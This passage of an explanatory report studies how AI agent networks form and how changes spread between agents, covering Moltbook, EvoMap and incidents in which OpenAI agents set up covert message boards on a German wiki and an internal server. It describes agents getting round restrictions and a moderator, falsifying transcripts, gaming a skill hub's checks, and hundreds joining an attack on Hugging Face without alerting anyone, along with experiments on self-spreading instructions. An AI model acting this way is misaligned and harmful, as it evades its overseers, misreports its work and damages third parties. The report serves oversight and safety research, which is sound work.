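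Outside correction needs an experiment of its own, with four groups of agents that start out identical and evolve on the same tasks:

- one receives no correction;
- one receives corrections from people who know the safety standard;
- one receives just as many corrections about something irrelevant, such as spelling;
- one has a frozen copy of the original agent check every update.

If only the safety corrections prevent the decline, preventing it probably requires new information about the standard. If the frozen copy works just as well, preserving the original standard is enough, even in isolation. Each group needs several separately evolved agents, safety tests that were not used in the corrections, and a count of completed harmless tasks.

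## Mapping the networks that people build for agents

A harmful note in an agent's memory may have come from another agent. To find out which one, an investigator needs a map of everything that can carry text, code or weights between agents.

### Nodes, links and shared stores

A network map is a directed graph, made of points called nodes and arrows called links. *RADAR* (2026), which presents a method for designing teams of agents, represents each agent as a node defined by its language model, role, accumulated knowledge and tools. If the agents can change themselves, each node also needs a date, because an agent may behave differently today than it did last month.

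An arrow on a network map should point the way information travels, which isn't always the direction of the visible action. In the study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, Ning Li drew an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever A commented on B's post. A normally has to read the post to comment on it, but B may never read the comment. To trace how an idea spread through posts, an investigator would have to reverse these arrows.

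The map also has to show influence that passes through shared files instead of messages. Suppose the service agents of two shops share a file of tips. On Monday, agent A writes in the file that refunds please customers. On Thursday, agent B reads the tip and starts offering refunds. A has changed B's behavior, but the message log is empty. The map should include the file as a node, with one arrow from A to the file and another from the file to B. Each arrow needs a time, because A's tip can't have reached B if B last opened the file on Sunday. The file node also keeps the map readable. If ten agents read and write the same file, the map needs 20 arrows, compared with 90 if it links every agent directly to every other.

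A shared model and an owner who runs several agents each need a node for the same reason. If one person gives fifty agents the same instruction, the agents will behave alike even if they have never been in contact.

Investigators also have to decide whether an arrow from A to B means that A is allowed to write to B, that A did write to B, or that A's message changed what B did. They can find permissions in the settings and messages in the logs, but they need an experiment to show an effect. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates how much each link in a team contributes to the result, because existing methods for designing teams reveal little about which links matter.

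### Teams and learned connections

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical ways to connect a team of agents. In a layered team, each group passes its work to the next. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team lets agents talk directly, and a shared message pool lets all agents read from one place. A map of a coordinator with nine workers needs only 18 arrows, two for each worker, and the coordinator's log should contain every message. But if the workers also edit the same code repository, they can influence each other in ways the log doesn't show.

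People drew the connections in early agent teams by hand, but GPTSwarm (Zhuge et al., 2024) learns them. According to *AQA* (2024), each node in GPTSwarm is a single operation, such as sending a prompt to a model, so one agent may take up several nodes.

Trying every possible network would take too long, since 20 possible links already allow more than a million combinations. GPTSwarm therefore gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability of including that link. The software draws several networks at random using these weights, runs them on tasks and scores the results. It then raises the weights of links that were more common in successful networks. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) gives the rule for estimating the direction of change:

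(1/M) · Σ u(G(i)) · ∇ log p(G(i))

M is the number of sampled networks, u(G(i)) is the score of network i, and p(G(i)) is the probability of drawing it. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. For one link with weight θ, this rate is 1/θ if the network includes the link and −1/(1 − θ) if it doesn't. Suppose θ is 0.5 and the software draws four networks, two with the link and two without. Both networks with the link solve the task and score 1. Of the two without it, one solves the task and scores 1, and the other scores 0. The estimate is (2 + 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55.

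A link's weight can rise by luck when few of the sampled networks include that link. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) re-ran GPTSwarm with starting weights of 0.10 and 20 networks per round, so at first each link would appear in only about two of the 20.

A weight of 0.9 means the software will usually include the link. The weight doesn't show how many messages pass along the link or how strongly they affect the receiver. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm's method mostly made teams more efficient by removing links, and did less to improve their results. This suggests that many of the removed links had made little difference to the results.

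Later systems are harder to map because their connections keep changing. G-Designer generates a new network for each task, and AgentNet, as *Waggle* (2026) describes it, updates its links based on outcomes. *QueenBee* (2026) presents a self-improving system that also designs when agents communicate and how they process what they receive. For these systems, investigators need a record of the network each task used.

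### Skill registries

In a registry, two agents are linked when one installs an item that the other published. An agent may install a skill months after it was published, without any contact with the publisher. ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw agents, is a passive store of skills. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) points out that nobody has to validate or maintain the skills there, so outdated and insecure ones can accumulate.

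EvoMap is a network that lets agents publish, score and improve skills. An agent with a new task first searches its own store, then EvoMap's central hub, and writes a new solution only if it finds none. The hub holds general guides for a type of task, called Genes, and specific solutions, called Capsules. Agents earn credits when their items are approved and again when other agents reuse them. Ye and colleagues collected almost 1.6 million items from 128,054 agents in February and March 2026.

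The hub approves and ranks items by a score that combines four others:

GDI = 0.35 · I + 0.30 · U + 0.20 · S + 0.15 · F

I is intrinsic quality, U is use by other agents, S is their votes and F is freshness. 99% of items had no votes and 99% had a usage score below 0.1, so intrinsic quality largely determined the ranking. Five of the six inputs to intrinsic quality come from the publishing agent, and the hub doesn't verify them. They include the agent's confidence in the solution and the number of lines it says it changed.

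To test the ranking, Ye and colleagues published abstracts of academic papers as if they were solutions. The abstracts outranked 65% of approved Capsules with typical values for the self-reported inputs, and 75% with the most favourable values. Inflating the inputs therefore helped only moderately. It is more worrying that text which solved nothing outranked most approved solutions even with typical values.

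EvoMap also relies on the publishing agent to choose the tests for its own work. Ye and colleagues found that over 84% of approved items were approved without any real test. Of the Genes, 66.0% had no tests at all and 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as a command that prints some text. To detect less obvious cases, the researchers ran the tests in an empty environment without the solution, since a test that passes there can't be checking the solution.

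Agents never downloaded 98% of the items on EvoMap, so a map of every item would make the agents look more closely connected than they are. Within groups of similar items, the ones that agents used had an average of 648 downloads and were usually among the oldest in their group. One faulty early Capsule could therefore affect more agents than thousands of later ones.

The map would also not show where most items came from. EvoMap has records that link a Capsule to the Genes behind it, but the researchers found only 95 such records for 792,481 Capsules. EvoMap was supposed to add the quality control that a passive store like ClawHub lacks, but neither a high rank nor approval shows that anyone tested an item.

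### Moltbook and its viral stories

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within three weeks it had over 2.8 million registered agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). But only 32,644 authors posted in its first 11 days. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) counted 175,886 authors by mid-April. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts owned 1.5 million of the registered agents. The size of the network depends on whether a node is a registration, an agent that posts or a human owner.

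Early posts alarmed many people. Agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, declare humanity obsolete and invent a secret language. In February, Li concluded, mainly from the timing of posts, that these viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, using a feature called the heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions had them use it to check the site at most once every four hours. Posts that agents make on their own should therefore come at regular intervals, while posts prompted by a person can come at any time. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours give about 1.1. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous and those above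 1 as influenced by people.

Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. None of the six viral stories that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular posters. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account classed as unclear, but such posts became seven times rarer after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. The origin of the secret language remained unclear. The habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's suggestions to agents.

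The percentages are less reliable than the conclusion about the viral stories. Li couldn't classify the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts, and an unreliable computer can also cause irregular gaps between posts. In an earlier version of the paper, irregular posters were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers, but neither pattern held up in the larger data set.

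Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown to check the method. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which Li explains by owners having to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also reports a surge of regular posters over the following days, and contradicts the first explanation by saying that those agents needed no manual reconnection. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain, since Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart.

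Other evidence still supports the main conclusion. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers traced one dramatic post to a person who had used the flaw. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

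A regular posting rhythm suggests only that a timer, rather than a person, started each post. It doesn't make the agent independent of people, since *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

### Did the agents learn from one another?

Some researchers did find signs of learning. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) examined 28,683 Moltbook posts and found agents sharing skills they had built and working on problems together. One skill tutorial drew about 74,000 comments. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) reports that agents also shared security practices, memory designs and workflows, a pattern it calls "consistent with peer learning".

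These studies show that agents shared potentially useful material, but they don't show that other agents adopted it. Comments are weak evidence of learning. Chen, Guan and colleagues found that 93% of comments were separate responses to a post rather than part of a conversation. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of an early set of 405,707 comments, almost all on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. On a map, they would look like the most connected agents on the site, although they were probably part of one coordinated operation.

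*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) instead tested whether agents' posts changed over time. The posts changed little, and neither votes nor direct contact with other agents affected them much.

Communities on Moltbook still became more distinct. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 of them over 100 days and found that their vocabularies grew apart. In some, posts also became more alike, as if members were copying each other, but long-standing members didn't become more alike. Newcomers tended to arrive with a style that already suited the community, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Researchers who mapped agents by linking those with similar posts would mistake this sorting for influence.

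Neither result rules out learning, because both studies measured what agents wrote on Moltbook. An agent could install a skill it had read about and keep posting in the same style. To test for learning, researchers would need to compare an agent's memory and skills before and after it read a post, and track the same changes over the same period in a similar agent that hadn't read it.

### Moltbook after February

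Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' approach to connecting agents through an "always-on directory".

Agents kept posting after the purchase was announced. Gautam and colleagues recorded a median of 20,421 posts a day in March and April. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, reports over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. That is only slightly more agents than in April, so if the counts are comparable, few new agents had started posting since then.

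Newer sites have the same problem with identity. In August, Rheingold (2026) linked to 1F916, a forum for agents with a notice on its front page that nothing stops humans from posting by hand.

### What a usable map records

Maps built from public data have large gaps. Gautam and colleagues collected at least one comment from only 23.8% of the posts that had any. They also withheld the list of which agents followed which, because it might reveal groups of agents with the same owner. Chen, Guan and colleagues found that Moltbook had removed 57,093 posts, mostly spam, between their two collections, so a map based only on the second collection would have missed those posts.

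The most important missing information is which agents read what, because an agent can read a post and change its behaviour without replying. Public download counts don't provide this, since they show only how often agents fetched an item.

| What to record | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's version, model, memory and tools | Its owner |
| Which agents belong to the same owner | The owner; the platform, if the accounts are linked |
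| Messages and posts, with times and deletions | The public in part; the platform more fully |
| Which agent fetched which post or skill, and when | The platform; each owner for their own agents |
| What the feed or search showed each agent | The platform; each owner for their own agents |
| What the agent saved afterwards | Its owner |
| Which agents run on the same copy of a model | Whoever runs the model |

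Only the platform is likely to have a complete record of what agents across the whole network fetched and what it showed them. What it showed them matters because agents often meet through the feed. In Li's Moltbook data, 85.9% of first contacts came from comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, so a change to the feed could change who influences whom.

The platform's logs normally don't record what an agent does after it fetches a post, and the owner's records may show a new note without its source. Investigators therefore need both sets of records, with matching agent names and synchronized clocks. Even then, a map of one platform misses any links that agents have formed elsewhere without anyone designing them.

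## Reconstructing the networks that agents built for themselves

In 2026, agents at OpenAI set up two message boards that nobody had planned. Agents doing ordinary web-search tasks set up the first on a public wiki, and agents taking a cybersecurity test set up the second on a server inside OpenAI's test environment. About 700 agents on the second board went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, the agents got past restrictions by using permitted services in ways OpenAI had not foreseen. In the second, they also exploited software flaws and used exposed credentials. Both boards kept the agents' messages, so investigators could work out how each network had formed.

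### A message board on a German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki about programming that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade.

The agents' tasks gave them a reason to share answers. Each task usually had five questions. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then more than 43 minutes of free time. It couldn't see the later questions in advance, and each had a time limit of about a minute. An agent that had already seen a later question could post the answer so that others didn't have to search for it. OpenAI had intended these agents to read the web but not to write on it.

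Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first test edits to May 11, on a wiki other than DSEWiki. On May 24, agents began to post lists of links on DSEWiki, and a moderator removed them on June 2. Activity jumped on June 16, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By then they were addressing each other directly. On June 19, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. The next day an agent posted a way around one of OpenAI's restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. The edits stopped on June 22, except for some on July 1 and 2.

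Anyone can check the posts and their dates, but the researchers had to infer who ran the agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* (ictbusiness.biz), about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. Someone outside OpenAI could have chosen such names or rented such servers, so this evidence was good but not conclusive. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026).

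The reason the edits suddenly stopped is still unconfirmed. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21, a day before the edits ended, which suggests that staff noticed the agents and shut them down. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-chosen names, but one agent may have used several.

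DSEWiki was not the only site. Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and the volunteers haven't linked most of the new sites to any company.

### The board that led to Hugging Face

The second network began with tasks that agents couldn't finish. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes an agent in training that had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach. On May 8, while looking for a way to the internet, it happened to leave a file on Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents install software packages. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The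 next day, other agents found such notes and began writing their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could read each other's notes without breaking in.

In early July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the server out. After finding that agents had taken administrator access, staff replaced the server with a clean copy and blocked the routes the agents had used. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again. The old messages were gone, but the agents still shared a server and had tasks they couldn't solve. Most of them also ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed.

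In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible, which the test's designers didn't intend. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of them came from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

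An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task as intended. It had noticed that many other agents used the same server and that it could create folders there, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A different board on the same server had started about five hours earlier but attracted far fewer agents. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board.

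The best evidence that blocked tasks drove agents to the board comes from OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Part of this difference may arise because agents stuck on hard tasks run for longer and so have more chances to find the board.

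### Rules, roles and a shared mistake

The agents' conventions grew out of practical problems. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first. Others then copied the idea. To avoid overwriting each other's work, agents posted messages asking for a "hold" or a "veto". On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents, and found an agent that trusted a signature without checking it.

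A few agents became coordinators. PHASEONE10841 sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more time left. While active, this successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. An agent's notes and plans could stay on the board after its run ended and shape what later agents did.

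Agents also spread a mistaken belief through the board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a model would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around the supposed check, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

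On July 10, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. Another agent confirmed the weakness and posted the method, and hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems.

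The two cases went through the same stages, but investigators know much more about the second because they could read the agents' reasoning.

| Stage | Public wiki | OpenAI's server |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked task | Posts describe very short time limits | Transcripts show agents concluding that tasks were impossible |
| Writable place | Known, but not why agents chose it | Known: a server the agents already used |
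| First message | Date known, motive inferred | Date, author and reasoning known |
| Others find it | Unexplained | Agents found it while searching the server |
| Conventions | Visible in posts, such as backup pages | Visible in posts, with reasons in transcripts |
| Shared methods | An agent says that a method worked | Transcripts show agents trying the methods |

### How did the agents find the same place?

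Agents that search the same server can easily find the same notes, but it is much harder to explain why thousands of posts ended up on one forgotten German wiki. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a board does not show how agents first converged on it. They might have had another undiscovered channel, found clues in their task instructions or on the public web, or reached the same idea independently.

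Willison suggests that training may have taught the model which wiki to use. If agents that visited DSEWiki got better scores, training would have made later agents more likely to go there, even without a message telling them to. Similarly, OpenAI found that training the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

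This makes the explanation plausible for the wiki, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, and the researchers don't know whether the wiki tasks were part of training or testing. OpenAI could check by giving the same search tasks to saved versions of the model from before and after May, each in a simulated web with no messages from other agents. If the later versions went to DSEWiki and the earlier ones didn't, training would be the likely reason.

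Similar habits on two boards don't prove that their agents were connected. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses the ZZZ pages on the wiki to explain why agents on OpenAI's server began their messages with "zz". But each habit also has a local explanation. A name starting with Z delayed deletion on the wiki, while the usual tool on the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put a message at the top. Wijk and colleagues add that PHASEONE10841 may have taken the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked". collusion.wiki also treats the two groups of agents as probably separate.

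Researchers have since tried to recreate the first steps. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line in the setup listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. A rule against using shared services didn't prevent this, so the paper recommends keeping such services out of test environments. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 models a board without mentioning other agents or asking for messages. When all the agents had the same tasks, models that did better alone tended to post more, so more capable models may form such networks more readily. But the agents in both experiments were told that a board existed, so the results can't explain how agents found a wiki that nobody had mentioned.

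### Were these agents "rogue"?

News reports often called the agents rogue, suggesting they had turned against their developer to pursue their own aims. One objection is that they were doing what training had taught them, which was to keep trying until they got a good score. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the test. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares both groups to people in a disaster, who turn to whatever channel still works when normal communication fails.

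The transcripts mostly support this account of the agents' aims. A model reviewed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and labeled 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels closely.

The reply is that agents with ordinary aims can still behave in unusual ways. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own description of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and almost all carried on. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The nature of the test doesn't fully explain this behaviour. As Mowshowitz argues, the agents on the wiki also worked around their restrictions and kept posting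 after a moderator intervened, though nobody had asked them to hack anything.

Some agents also agreed to experiments that could not help their own score and would probably end their run, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them believed they had already failed and so had less to lose, but self-interest alone doesn't explain why they agreed. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and this habit may have carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

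"Rogue" therefore fits the way these agents ignored limits they had recognised, but there is little evidence that they had a hidden goal. Testers who look only for hostile intentions could miss the next such network. They should also give agents some tasks the agents can't solve and a shared place to write, and watch what the agents do.

In their survey of safety in self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues note that self-evolution was not itself the failure in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's staff, not the agents, had trained the model. The board still served as a shared memory, because agents read what earlier ones had learned and acted on it. Self-evolving agents could save the same lessons in their own memories, where the lessons would remain even if the board were removed.

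### What the records could show

The researchers who studied the wiki relied on its page history, which preserved most deleted posts, and on records of visitors' addresses. These sources showed what agents had written and when, but not why they had written it or which agents had read a post without responding.

Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. By matching the two, they could often tell who had written a message, who had read it and what the reader did next, which they could not have done from either record alone.

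Their account changed as they received more data. The roughly 285 transcripts available during their second visit came from a search for signs of the intrusion and covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. At that stage, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project. From the larger set they received later, they learned that it was an agent's name and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

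To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Any investigator can use this check, and it is much better than judging completeness by the number of files.

Some gaps remained:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock.
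- Restarts had erased an estimated 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.
- At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool results. All the ones the investigators found were small tests, but a more careful forgery might have escaped them.
- OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained powers that could have let them alter it.

The investigators also couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and its first search for deception missed the falsified tool results. Investigators who rely on a model to read transcripts should use one that had no part in the incident, and have people check random samples of both what it flags and what it dismisses.

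### What came out late

OpenAI had several early signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert linked it to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for security incidents had not understood how important the board was when tests resumed in July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, and told the public the next day.

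The wiki stayed out of public view for longer. OpenAI set June 26 as the start of the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the server. By then, the main activity on the wiki had ended. Neither their report nor OpenAI's, both published on August 26, explicitly mentioned the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the case only after outside researchers and Reuters had made it public, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, according to Nolan.

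Mowshowitz quotes Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, who doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki case. Outside pressure might have led OpenAI to stop the tests, but its staff already knew about a message board on their own server and let the tests continue.

The late disclosure limited what the official investigation could explain. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6, although the first deliberate note on OpenAI's server dates from May 12. They could describe how the July board grew, but not how the model had come to use such boards. To explain that, an investigation has to go back to the first training run in which agents could write to a shared place, even if nobody noticed any harm at the time.

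## Measuring how a change spreads between agents

Agents on OpenAI's server adopted methods that other agents had posted on a shared board, but some might have worked out the same methods on their own. To find out how many, researchers would need a matching group of agents without the board. Measuring spread therefore requires experiments in which researchers decide which agent changes first and which agents it can reach.

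### Four routes

A change can pass between agents in a message, through a shared memory or file, as a copied skill, or through a model they all use.

| Route | What passes | How faithfully | How fast | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Text that the receiver acts on | Often poorly, since agents reword it | With each conversation | The receiver declines, or never mentions it again |
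| Shared memory or file | The same text for every reader | Exactly, until an agent edits or retells it | When each agent next opens the file | Someone corrects the file before agents copy from it |
| Copied skill | Instructions and often code | Exactly, unless the receiver edits it | When each agent installs or updates it | A check before installation, or a fixed version |
| Shared model | New weights | Exactly | For every agent at once, when the server loads them | A test before deployment |

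Suppose the refund lesson starts with one shop's agent. If that agent messages a second shop's agent, the second may reword the lesson and lose the detail that it was about late parcels. If the first agent writes the lesson in a shared file, every later reader gets its exact words. If it shares the lesson as a skill, the skill can include code that issues refunds the same way wherever it runs. If someone retrains the shared model on the first agent's conversations, other agents may start offering refunds with nothing in their memories to explain it.

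Experiments have mostly measured how changes spread through messages and files. A change to a shared model needs a different kind of test because it doesn't pass from one agent to the next. For example, when Irregular's coding agent replaced its own model, no agent had to persuade another.

### The reproduction number

The simplest model of spread comes from the study of epidemics. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one changed agent passes its change:

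R = contacts per day × chance of adoption per contact × days the change stays active

Suppose a changed agent has contact with 20 others a day, and each has a 2% chance of adopting the change. If the agent forgets the change after a day, it passes it to an average of 20 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.4 others, so R is 0.4. Ten such agents would pass the change to about four others, and those four to one or two, so it soon dies out. If the agent instead saves the change in memory and acts on it for 30 days, R rises to 20 × 0.02 × 30 = 12, even though the chance of adoption at each contact is still 2%. One agent then leads to 12 others, those to 144 and those to 1,728, as long as enough unchanged agents remain.

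*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses the same reasoning, but combines contacts and days into one number, the handoffs an agent makes while the change is active. If R is below one, the expected number of changed agents, including the first, is 1/(1 − R), or about 1.7 when R is 0.4. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the threshold in contacts. If p is the chance of adoption, a change tends to keep spreading when each changed agent meets more than 1/p others. When p is 2%, the threshold is 50 contacts, which an agent with 20 a day passes on the third day.

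The figure of 12 applies when the agent meets 600 different agents in a month. If it meets the same 20 every day, and each meeting has an independent 2% chance of passing on the change, each of them has a 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45% chance of adopting it within the month, so R is about 9. If agents that decline once always decline, only the first meeting with each one counts, and R is 0.4 again. Researchers therefore need to find out whether repeated meetings make adoption more likely.

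R also doesn't measure how quickly a change spreads. With an R of 2, the tenth round of copying adds about a thousand agents, whether the ten rounds take ten hours or ten months.

### From one agent to the next

In 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that an instruction could copy itself from one model to another through messages sent within a connected team, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks* cites their work in calling for better tests of how attacks spread between agents. Later experiments followed changes over more steps.

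Papadopoulos and colleagues began with teams of six coding agents. They gave one agent an idea to promote, such as a deep love of whales, and let it send only direct messages. After 30 turns, a judge model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as an adopter only if the file clearly advocated the idea. Harmless ideas spread through the team when the first agent could message everyone. Adoption was low when it could message only one agent, who could then message the rest, because the idea often failed to spread beyond that second agent. The first layout therefore mostly measured how persuasive one agent was, rather than whether adopters would pass the idea on.

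Their second experiment tested this directly. Two agents met briefly, and the software then wiped their contexts, so a change could survive only in their files. At each step, the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings, divided among the agents that had adopted the change in the previous step. They could therefore measure the chance of adoption at every step without doubling the number of meetings each time.

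One set of texts told agents to carry out an action and pass the text on. The first agent succeeded in 61% of its meetings. Later agents succeeded in 55% if they had saved the text in their identity file, which the software shows the model at every start, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. In 68% of this second group's meetings, the attempt failed on the sender's side, for example because the sender never mentioned the text. A change can therefore stay on disk for 30 days but affect what the agent does on only a few of them, and the last factor in R should count only those days.

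At a rate of 55%, a change needs only two meetings per agent to keep spreading. But the texts came from an automated search for ones that spread well, so an ordinary lesson about parcels would probably have a much lower rate.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates how a change spreads through files. Each assistant had a private memory and could not message the others, but their users exchanged ordinary documents. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, three assistants started with an altered file. The change eventually reached 60–80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those on two other models. Assistants that adopted it early each passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. This average, R, later fell below one as fewer unchanged assistants remained.

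In smaller simulations, assistants that read an altered file adopted the change 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the files that unchanged assistants read were altered, so spread depended more on how often assistants encountered altered files than on whether they then adopted the change. Files also kept the change available for a long time. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of the 30 adoptions, over 41 time steps. As in the message experiments, the researchers had optimised the text to spread, and an outside service helped keep the copies intact, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

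### Adoption depends on the setting

How likely agents are to adopt a change can depend heavily on who presents it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) passed a medical case along a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended the right treatment, and the third recommended a wrong one. In ten runs, the last two agents never followed the wrong advice. In ten others, the last two agents' prompts described the third agent as highly experienced, while noting that authorities may be wrong, and they followed its advice every time.

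In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, seven agents that relied on popular sources outnumbered three that checked specialist ones. The final summary presented a false news story as true in six of ten runs. The experiment had no version with the numbers reversed, so it can't show whether the size of the majority or the prestige of its sources was responsible.

Agents may also continue unsafe work that they would not have started. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* reports tests of four model set-ups on 20 scenarios each. The agents took a harmful action in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unfinished unsafe work and an instruction to continue. The rates for inherited work were 5–45 percentage points higher than when a user asked for the same action directly. The tests covered only one handoff and used unsafe work that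 the researchers had produced with a modified model. They estimate the chance that an agent adopts a change, but not the number of contacts or how long the change stays active, so R can't be calculated from them.

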